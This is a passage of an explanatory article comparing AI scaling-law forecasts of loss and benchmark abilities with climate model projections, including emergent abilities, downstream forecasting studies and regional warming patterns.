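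The open project Marin has since run a test that outsiders can check. It trained a series of models, Delphi, by one fixed recipe and registered its forecast before the largest run. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters. By Besiroglu's constants, a 0.2% error in loss at that size is equivalent to misjudging the compute by about a tenth.

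The recipe contributed a lot to this success. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasting methods on the seven largest Delphi runs. Marin's forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted in the ordinary way to the smaller runs, missed by 0.149. With the ordinary fit as the baseline, Marin's skill score is about 0.88.

Percentage errors in loss can make a forecast look more accurate than it is, because much of the loss is a fixed minimum that any forecaster would get right. *Predict before you train* (2026) applied the method to particle physics and predicted the losses of five models to within 0.7%, including one trained with more than 100 times the fitted compute. From the smallest to the largest of the five, the measured loss fell by 0.0276 and the predicted loss by 0.0240, so the forecast understated the improvement by about 13%.

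Developers also use small runs to choose between training methods. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "ladder" of increasingly large models. The developers test each proposed change at every size and calculate how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the same loss. The small runs predict the final one only if they are trained under the same constraints. For example, a large run may have to repeat some of its text, while a small run has enough text to avoid repetition. Beam's developers limited the small runs' data to imitate this shortage.

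Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, has scaling laws of its own, but they are newer and less tested. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on the question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They measured how often the model solved problems that were of the same kind as its training problems but had been kept out of training. This rate cannot exceed 100%, so they fitted an S-shaped curve:

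R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^k)

R is the success rate, R₀ is the rate before this stage and R_max is the ceiling. C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute at which half of the possible gain is reached, and k sets how steep the curve is. Some training methods improved quickly but had a low ceiling, so the best method at a small scale could be worse at a larger one. The researchers used the first part of a run of 100,000 chip-hours to predict the rest, and the results matched the prediction. But they extended the curve only about twofold, compared with 300-fold for Delphi and 10,000-fold for GPT-4.

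All these forecasts concern the quantity that training directly improves. Abilities are harder to predict. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary scaling law underestimated the largest Delphi model's score on school mathematics problems by 13 percentage points.

### Equally good fits with different futures

Even when a curve forecasts successfully, other curves may have fitted the small runs just as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted Hoffmann's formula in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as closely as the standard fit, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. Depending on the dataset, the most pessimistic curve required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one to reach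 the same loss.

Part of this spread arose because the standard method missed the best fit, in one case by a wide margin. But better fitting does not always remove the spread. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit but still differed by a factor of 75.

These factors are large because the curves become very flat. By Besiroglu's constants, 100 times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by only about 4%. A small uncertainty in loss therefore means a huge uncertainty in compute, and so in cost and timing. The law may be accurate enough to predict the loss of a planned model, yet nearly useless for predicting when models will reach a certain loss.

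Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the fitted range, partly because they are calculated as if the formula were correct. Researchers have not settled on a formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines Hoffmann's separate exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data.

### Can theory supply the exponents?

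Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Physicists later derived the gas law from the motion of molecules. Kaplan's team hoped for a similar derivation of their laws but did not have one.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared their fitted exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with existing mathematical results. Results for simple two-layer networks suggest that α should be 0.5, and the theory of step-by-step training gives 0.5 as the upper limit for β. If α were 0.5, doubling a model's size would remove 29% of the loss caused by its limited size; at the fitted value, it removes 21%. The theory supports the general form of the formula but does not predict the fitted exponents.

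Other explanations start from the structure of the data. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a theory in which a few patterns account for most of the variation in a dataset, and each further pattern accounts for less, according to a power law. Larger models and datasets capture more of the patterns, so the loss follows a power law too. The theory also implies that model size and data should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann's team found. However, it derives the exponent for the loss from the exponent for the data, which it takes as given.

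Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn separate skills in order of how often the text requires them. A model with room for n skills therefore learns the n most common ones and lacks the rest. If the text requires the kth most common skill with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1+s), the total loss from the missing skills shrinks roughly as 1 ÷ n^s. If n also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, α equals s. An α of 0.34 would then mean that the frequency falls as 1 ÷ k^1.34.

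This would explain how total loss can fall steadily even though each skill may appear abruptly. But to predict α, someone would have to list the skills and their frequencies beforehand, whereas Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in models that were already trained.

A 2026 paper by Cagnetta and colleagues, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language*, comes closer to a real prediction. They measured how quickly the link between two words in a text collection weakens as the distance between them grows, and how much easier the next word is to guess when more of the preceding text is known. From these measurements they calculated the exponent for data with no adjustable constants, and it matched the exponent observed in small models trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. They have not done the same for model size or for the huge mixed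 datasets used to train leading models.

Climate scientists derived both the logarithmic shape of the forcing formula and its coefficient from laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide before they had a warming trend to fit. Their advantage over AI forecasters is smaller in the next step, from forcing to warming, where they still rely on tuning and observation to account for clouds. In AI, the constants A and B have no meaning outside the experiment that produced them. They change with the training text and even with how developers split words into tokens, so a new kind of data requires new training runs.

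### Many small models and a single planet

AI researchers can repeat an experiment with one thing changed, which is how Porian and colleagues traced Kaplan's error to its causes. Climate scientists cannot check whether aerosols hid a higher climate sensitivity by rerunning the 20th century without them, and natural tests such as the Pinatubo eruption are rare and brief. But the thermometer record comes from the full-size planet, and climate models did not have to extrapolate far, because carbon dioxide rose by only a quarter between 1970 and 2017. AI forecasters routinely extend their curves to hundreds of times the compute they have tested.

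Repeating small training runs reduces random error, but it cannot reveal an effect that appears only in large runs or a flaw that distorts every small run in the same direction. Kaplan's results looked very regular, and so did Porian's reproduction of them, in which a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation, but the slope was still wrong. A close fit within the tested range is therefore weak evidence about what happens beyond it.

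Climate scientists have only one planet to test their models against, so the main danger is that a model's errors cancel. This happened in some climate models, where strong aerosol cooling offset high sensitivity. Scaling laws have a similar problem, because a higher minimum loss with steeper exponents can fit the same small training runs as a lower minimum with shallower exponents. An AI company can find out which is right by training a larger model, if it can afford one, while climate scientists have to wait or find evidence outside the temperature record.

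At the largest scale, AI researchers often have a single observation too. Marin trained three copies of its models at 10²¹ and 10²² operations but only one at 10²³, and Hoffmann and colleagues note that developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once. Researchers wait much less time for a new largest model than for another few decades of warming, so tests of scaling laws can accumulate quickly. But each test applies to one training recipe, and developers often change the recipe before the next large run.

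## Does falling loss tell us what an AI system will be able to do?

Models with lower loss, meaning they predict text better, also tend to do better on tests, but the loss does not show which abilities a new model will have. Researchers can often predict a somewhat larger model's score on a task to within a few percentage points when small models already score above chance, but ordinary forecasts have missed by around 20 points when small models score close to zero.

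Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about why abilities are harder to predict than loss. Some think abilities really do appear suddenly as models grow, while others think the jumps come mostly from how tests are scored.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), a group at Anthropic, described the problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They accepted that loss falls predictably and that performance on many tasks improves with it on average. But they gave three examples of a single ability improving abruptly:

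- Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters managed 8%, and the one with 175 billion managed 80%.
- Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%.
- The share of programs by a Google model that solved the set problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size to 138 billion parameters. It had hardly risen over the previous hundredfold increase.

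Ganguli and colleagues explained that any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while the total loss changes smoothly. They also noted that people can ask these models for almost anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone asks for it. Until then, forecasters have no scores for that ability to extrapolate from.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples from published results. Three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at about 2 × 10²² training operations, and above-chance scores on MMLU appeared at about 3 × 10²³.

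One of their cases shows how this can mislead a forecaster. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which used roughly eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed.

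The amount of compute at which an ability appears also differs between families of models, so a forecaster who knows it for one family could still be wrong about another. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored near chance but a PaLM model less than half their size did better. They suggested better training data and design changes as possible reasons for the difference.

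### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), three computer scientists at Stanford, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps come mainly from all-or-nothing marking. As loss falls smoothly, the model's probability of getting each token right rises smoothly too. But many tests give a mark only if every token is right. If an answer has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then:

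probability that the whole answer is right ≈ pⁿ

For a task with ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, but the second stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it will seem to have no ability.

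Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many digits would have to change to make each answer correct, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on perfect answers.

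They then looked at the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the group switched from the second metric to the Brier score, which also accounts for the probability the model gives each option.

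Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answers while their scores were still near chance. But they noted that nobody could predict from this when the scores would start to rise.

### Why users still see jumps

The metric argument shows that many abilities develop gradually before they appear in test scores. However, people usually need the whole task done correctly, so the steep second column of the table is the one that matters to them. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run.

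In principle, a forecaster could predict the chance of success per step and then calculate the chance of completing the whole task. But small errors in the per-step estimate become large errors in the estimate for the whole task. If the forecaster expects 90% per step and the true value is between 88% and 92%, the chance of completing ten steps is between 28% and 43%. For a task with 100 steps, an increase from 98% to 99% per step raises the chance of completing the task from 13% to 37%.

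The formula also assumes that errors on different steps are independent, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge is not true. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right because it solves nine tasks in ten perfectly and gets every step of the tenth wrong. It then completes 90% of the tasks instead of the 35% given by the formula, even though its average accuracy per step is the same.

Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not measure how likely a model is to get each step of a particular task right. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the Stanford group had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes such abilities as hard to predict from smaller models.

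### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice questions are also hard to predict, even though the questions don't require a long chain of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues examined why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed their training compute.

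A language model assigns probability to every possible continuation of a text, including continuations that aren't among the listed answers to a multiple-choice question. The researchers first measured the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this quantity had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability given to the listed answers, about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The percentage fell further when they recorded only whether the model's top choice was right.

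Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it divides the rest evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the remaining 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as that of the right one. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

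Averaging over many questions does not remove this problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and an opposite change on another question will not necessarily offset it. The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it did not help much here, although it had smoothed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper. A smoother graph is therefore not necessarily easier to extrapolate.

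Schaeffer's group found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases. They suggested that researchers might be able to fit a separate trend for each wrong answer, but did not show that such trends would hold for larger models.

### Tasks that do not follow the curve

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) asked how often predictable scaling occurs. They checked 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models to see whether performance followed a straight line after they transformed the loss with a simple formula. It did for 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, rose and fell again, varied erratically or showed no trend.

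The result also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. They tested how well models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code.

The 39% figure may understate how many tasks can be forecast. A task whose scores follow an S-shaped curve counts as a failure, although a different formula might fit it. Some failures also come from the choice of models. A yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but it showed a trend in another set with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues describe their finding as a limit of current practice that better methods may overcome.

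Differences in training data explain part of the irregularity. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on tests of common sense and reasoning. Published models with equal loss also differed in their MMLU scores. Ge and colleagues then gave some tokens more weight than others when calculating the loss. On six benchmarks, this weighted loss predicted scores with a mean squared error of about 0.001, or a typical error of about 3 percentage points.

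Loss corresponds to capability much more closely when the pretraining data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which this correspondence held across changes in model size, design and training settings, as long as the pretraining data did not change. Developers can often meet this condition when comparing their own models, but outside forecasters comparing models from different companies usually can't, because the companies use different data. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from later training, such as o3's improvement over GPT-4o.

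### Predicting scores directly from compute

Many researchers forecast a benchmark score in two stages, first predicting loss from compute and then the score from loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a group at Apple, left out the middle stage in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They used the formula:

−ln(Q) = A ÷ C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the group first rescaled Q so that random guessing scores zero. If a model scores 30% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises the score to 47%, and a hundred times raises it to 62%. The formula's S-shaped curve can describe a slow start followed by faster gains.

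The group ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and tested the models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They fitted the curves to the smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with a range from 0.5 points on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

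In a separate comparison, predicting loss first made the forecasts less accurate. The direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. The two-stage curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse, because errors in the first stage carried over into the second.

These results look much better than the 39% that Lourie and colleagues found, but the test was easier in several ways. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and one mixture of data for the main forecasts. When they fitted the formula, they also left out results less than 5 points above chance, where emergent abilities are hard to foresee. They state that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Models trained only on general web text performed at chance on mathematics and programming,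 so the researchers could not fit a curve.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to forecast scores using models that still scored near zero. They gave each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. With enough help, even small models got some answers right, and their scores rose smoothly as the help increased. They fitted one curve relating scores to both compute and help, and used it to predict how a larger model would score without help.

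They applied this method to the Delphi models' scores on GSM8K, where an ordinary scaling law had missed by 13 points. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the 25.9% score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points. Across five combinations of model family and benchmark, including competition mathematics and very hard expert questions, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

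This supports the view that abilities improve before test scores show it. It also suggests that forecasts may be possible at a thousand times the tested compute, at least for some tasks. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to act as a teacher. Researchers can use it to forecast when a model will solve a known kind of problem, but not when it will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

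### Better signals than average loss

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging the loss over many tokens discards useful information. They trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks, using records of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network received data from the first 20% of a new run, including the probability the model gave each token in a sample of text, and predicted the scores for the rest of the run.

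The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve based on loss, even though the researchers gave the curve an advantage by supplying the true future loss. On unfamiliar models with up to 12 billion parameters, the standard curve's error was about four times as large as on models like those used to fit it. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, so its uncertainty estimates were about right.

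Hu and colleagues also trained one version that used only past scores and another that used past scores and the average loss. The version without loss was more accurate on eight of the ten main benchmarks, so average loss added little to what the scores already showed. But all these forecasts covered the later part of a training run that had already begun, which is easier than predicting the performance of a model that nobody has started to train.

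Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones. The researchers combined 80 such measures to rank 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming.

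They chose the combination using four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible pair. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, where 1 would mean the same order. Ranking by loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36. In a separate test on single training runs, the expert-solution measures predicted scores at up to 18 times the compute with about half the error of existing methods. However, a ranking shows only which model will do better, not whether either will be good enough for a given job.

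### Averages, short distances and upper limits

Forecasts work best for averages over many tasks, for models only a little larger than those already tested, and for the highest score that developers are likely to reach with a given amount of compute.

Lourie's 46 tasks illustrate the first of these. In the original study, Gadre and colleagues found that individual tasks were hard to predict but the average over many tasks followed a clearer trend. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI similarly used models with a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems, even though performance on single problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

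In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of publicly available models and six benchmarks to estimate the score that 98% of models would not exceed at each amount of pretraining compute, even after later training. They fitted these upper limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually about three months later.

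On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The limits also mostly held for about 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026. But compute accounted for only part of this success. Across all six benchmarks, the average gap between the intended and actual share was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single fixed limit that ignored compute. With the fixed limit as the baseline, the skill score is about 0.39.

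Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest, so a forecast that treated the early limit as permanent would have been far too low. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the limit rose from 15% to 52%.

Forecasts for the leading models have larger errors. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on 38 models by predicting the scores of later models from earlier ones. The best method predicted an index of general ability from a model's release date, then converted the index into benchmark scores. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points. Predicting scores directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points. The worst method used compute to predict users'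 ratings of chatbots, then used those ratings to predict scores, and its error was 19.7 points.

The group then forecast that the best AI agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026. This was about 6 points too high, and the human forecasters' median missed by almost the same amount. The group had warned that its forecast might be too low because it ignored gains from letting models reason for longer.

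They also found that the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with their simple set of tools and 62% with the best publicly known set, although its pretraining loss was the same in both cases.

The table compares the main forecasts. Their errors cannot be used to rank the methods, because the forecasts differ in their tasks, how far they extrapolate and the quantities measured.

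| Study | Tasks | Models | How far ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 benchmarks | Up to 17 billion parameters | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tasks | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | The last 80% of a training run | 1.99 points on average |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | 3 mathematics and expert-level benchmarks | Five model families | Up to 1,000 times the compute | 4.3 points (median) |
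| Zhang and colleagues | 6 benchmarks | Thousands of public models | About three months | 2.2 points in the share of models below the limit |
| Pimpale and colleagues | 6 benchmarks | 38 models | The next group of models by release date | 8.2 to 19.7 points, depending on the method |

All these studies began with an existing test whose answers researchers could check. None predicted from loss or compute alone when a model would gain an ability that no earlier model had shown and for which nobody had a worked solution.

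## Is predicting AI abilities like predicting regional climate?

Predicting one AI ability is like predicting one region's climate, because in both cases the average is easier to predict than its parts. Climate models have predicted global temperature well, but fewer than 1% of recent simulations match the temperature trend across the tropical Pacific, and few match the rise in extreme heat in Western Europe.

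Predicting AI abilities is only partly like predicting regional climate. Climate scientists know the equations for how air and water move and heat up, and they know in advance which regions exist. AI forecasters have no equation that connects loss to abilities, and no complete list of abilities.

### Why the global average is easier

The energy stored in the air and ocean above one spot can change in two ways. Radiation can enter or leave at the top of the atmosphere, and winds and currents can carry heat in or out at the sides. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, start from this balance:

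change in stored energy = net gain from radiation + net heat carried in from the sides

For the planet as a whole, the second term is zero, because heat that leaves one place arrives in another. A forecaster can therefore misjudge the winds and still get the global total roughly right, but the same mistake could ruin a forecast for France. The pattern of warming does have some effect on the total, because some regions lose extra heat to space more easily than others.

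Chance also matters less for the global average. The climate fluctuates even when greenhouse gases stay constant, and some of this internal variability cancels when regions are averaged. If 100 regions each varied independently by 0.5°C, their average would vary by only 0.05°C. Real regions vary together to some extent, as they do during El Niño, so less of the variation cancels.

Rainfall is harder to project than temperature because its natural swings are large compared with the change that greenhouse gases cause. It also depends heavily on where the winds carry moisture.

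### Pattern scaling

The simplest way to get a local projection from a global one is pattern scaling, which treats local warming as a fixed multiple of global warming. The Royal Statistical Society's *How local warming is related to global warming* gives two examples. Climate models projected 1.6°C of global warming between 2015 and the end of the century, with 1.8°C in London and 2.8°C in Moscow. The multiples are:

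London: 1.8 ÷ 1.6 = 1.125

Moscow: 2.8 ÷ 1.6 = 1.75

If a different emissions path led to only 1°C of further global warming, the method would give about 1.1°C for London and 1.75°C for Moscow without another climate model run.

Giani and colleagues explain why the multiples stay nearly constant. In the simplest case, a region's warming equals its forcing divided by the extra energy it sheds per degree of warming. Suppose two equal regions each receive 2 watts per square metre, and one sheds 2 watts per degree while the other sheds 1. They warm by 1°C and 2°C, and the average is 1.5°C. If the forcing doubles, all three figures double, so the multiples don't change.

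The planet has not yet fully warmed in response to its forcing, but Giani and colleagues show that the multiples also hold if forcing grows roughly exponentially. They compared the lowest and highest standard emissions scenarios and found almost the same multiples over land, the tropical ocean and the ice-free Southern Ocean. The method is less reliable where aerosol pollution changes the pattern of forcing, and in the Arctic, where melting ice makes the response uneven. Average Arctic warming still stayed between three and four times the global figure.

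More complicated methods have struggled to improve on this. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) compared a linear method much like pattern scaling with ClimaX, a neural network with 100 million parameters. The linear method reproduced climate models' results more accurately on three of four regional quantities, including temperature and rainfall. With revised test data, the linear method was still the most accurate on temperature, but a deep learning method could beat it on rainfall.

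These results show that pattern scaling imitates climate models well. They don't show that the models put the warming in the right places.

### How regional projections have done

A 1989 projection got much of the regional pattern of warming right. Ronald Stouffer, Syukuro Manabe and Kirk Bryan simulated the atmosphere and ocean as carbon dioxide rose. In *Assessing temperature pattern projections made in 1989*, Stouffer and Manabe (2017) compared the projection with the observed temperature change between 1961–1990 and 1991–2015. As projected, land warmed faster than the nearby ocean, the far north warmed most and the Southern Ocean warmed little. The model also projected a patch of very weak warming in the northern North Atlantic, which was less pronounced in the observations.

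This tested where warming would be strongest, not how strong it would be. The simulated changes were about five times as large as the observed ones because the simulation had run until carbon dioxide doubled. Stouffer and Manabe therefore made each colour on the model's map represent a change five times as large as on the map of observations.

A stricter test used forecasts with stated probabilities. In 2006 Räisänen and Ruokolainen forecast how local temperature and rainfall in 2011–2020 would differ from 1971–2000. If their forecast ranges were right, 10% of the actual changes should have fallen outside them. Räisänen reports in *Probabilistic forecasts of near-term climate change* that 9% of the changes in annual temperature and 20% of the changes in annual rainfall fell outside the ranges. Part of the rainfall error may come from the observations, which are much less certain than those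 for temperature.

The good temperature result does not necessarily mean the models had the regional pattern right. Van Oldenborgh, Doblas-Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Verification of regional model trends*, checked an ensemble of models against trends from 1950 to 2011. The range of simulated temperature trends was wide enough, but only because the models differed in how much global warming they simulated. After the group removed that difference, observed local trends fell among the models' most extreme 5%, at either end, two to four times as often as they should have. Räisänen's ranges may have benefited from the same difference.

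*Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on 27 climate trends and rates how well models reproduce each one.

| Rating | Number of trends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | Global temperature, total water vapour, ocean heatwaves, Arctic warming |
| Right direction, wrong or doubtful size | 7 | Rainfall contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics, Earth's energy imbalance |
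| Discrepancy | 6 | Tropical Pacific temperatures, summer heat in Western and Central Europe, humidity in dry regions |
| Uncertain | 4 | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia, southern storm tracks |

All six discrepancies are regional. For example, models correctly simulate the rise in the total amount of water vapour in the atmosphere, but they also simulate rising humidity near the ground in dry regions, where observations show no rise on average.

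The table doesn't give a reliable hit rate, because, as Simpson and colleagues warn, researchers can publish a discrepancy more easily than a success, and anyone who checks enough regions will find some mismatches by chance. Some past discrepancies also came from faulty comparisons. Scientists thought that winter cold extremes in the Northern Hemisphere were increasing, contrary to the models, until Blackport and colleagues accounted for changes in where measurements were available. The corrected record shows a decline, as the models do.

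### The tropical Pacific

The Pacific mismatch has been harder to explain. In most models, greenhouse gases warm the eastern tropical Pacific faster than the west. Since 1979 the opposite has happened, and the temperature difference between the warm west and the cooler east has grown. Simpson and colleagues found only one simulation out of 495 with a trend as large as the best estimate from observations. Measurement error doesn't explain the mismatch, since only 20 simulations exceeded even the lowest observational estimate.

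Natural fluctuations alone are unlikely to explain the recent equatorial Pacific trend. Planton, Vialard and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends*, found that models do underestimate these fluctuations, partly because they rarely produce extreme El Niños. But even after the group corrected for this, only about 5% of simulations matched the observed trend.

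Missing detail in the models is another possible cause. According to the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *New Generation of Climate Models Sheds First Light on Long-Standing Pacific Puzzle* (2026), a group led by Sarah Kang reproduced the observed pattern for the first time, using a model with a grid spacing of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the air. The fine grid captures ocean eddies a few tens of kilometres across. As the air warms, these eddies carry less heat towards Antarctica, which cools the Pacific part of the Southern Ocean. Winds and currents spread the cooling north, and low clouds strengthen it by reflecting sunlight. The group does not yet know which features of the model allowed it to reproduce the pattern.

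The cooling may also be temporary. Eduardo Moreno-Chamarro and colleagues describe 280 simulations in which they suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, in the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific* (2026). The eastern Pacific first fluctuated at random, then cooled relative to its surroundings, and after several decades warmed more than the west. If the real ocean is in the second phase, the long-term projections could still be right, even though the models got the past 45 years wrong.

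Simpson and colleagues think that the models' excessive warming in the eastern Pacific probably also makes them overestimate global warming.

### Summer heat in Western Europe

Hausfather reports that Western Europe had its hottest summer on record in 2026. One summer is weak evidence of a trend, but the region's extreme heat has also increased faster over the long term than climate models simulated. *Heat extremes in Western Europe increasing faster than simulated* (Vautard, Cattiaux and colleagues, 2023) examines the hottest day of each summer from 1950 to 2022. The temperature on that day rose by 3.4°C for each degree of global warming, the fastest rate in any region of that size. Only 4 of 273 simulations had a larger rise.

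The researchers then separated the effect of changing winds from the direct effect of a warmer climate. They replaced each day's temperatures with those from another day with similar winds, and adjusted them to the same level of global warming. Any trend that remained had to come from changes in the winds. Winds accounted for about 0.8°C of the 3.4°C of warming, mainly because hot air from the south arrived more often. Winds contributed less than this in all 170 simulations they could analyse this way. The rest of the warming was broadly consistent with the models.

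Vautard and colleagues could not tell whether the models respond too weakly to greenhouse gases and other drivers or have too little natural variability. If the models respond too weakly, their projections of future heat are too low. If they have too little natural variability, the recent trend could either slow or continue.

The models predicted the summer average of daily maximum temperatures better than they predicted the hottest day. That average rose by 2.4°C per degree of global warming, and the mismatch between models and observations was not statistically significant. In *Why climate models underestimate the exacerbated summer warming in Western Europe*, Schumacher, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that, over the shorter period since 1980, models tend to underestimate average summer warming too.

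A model can get a regional figure right because two errors cancel. Dong and Sutton (2025) found that the latest models match the rate of European warming only because they overestimate the rate of global warming. For example, if the world warms by 1°C and Europe by 2°C, the correct multiple for Europe is 2. A model that shows the world warming by 1.25°C and Europe warming 1.6 times as much also gives 2°C for Europe. Multiplying the correct global figure by 1.6 would give only 1.6°C.

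### What carries over to AI

Scores on single AI tasks often change irregularly as models scale up, while the average over many tasks is smoother, much as regional climate is less smooth than the global average. In both fields, people also need the more specific forecasts. A city planning for heatwaves can't rely on the global mean temperature, and a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can break into computers rather than how well it predicts text.

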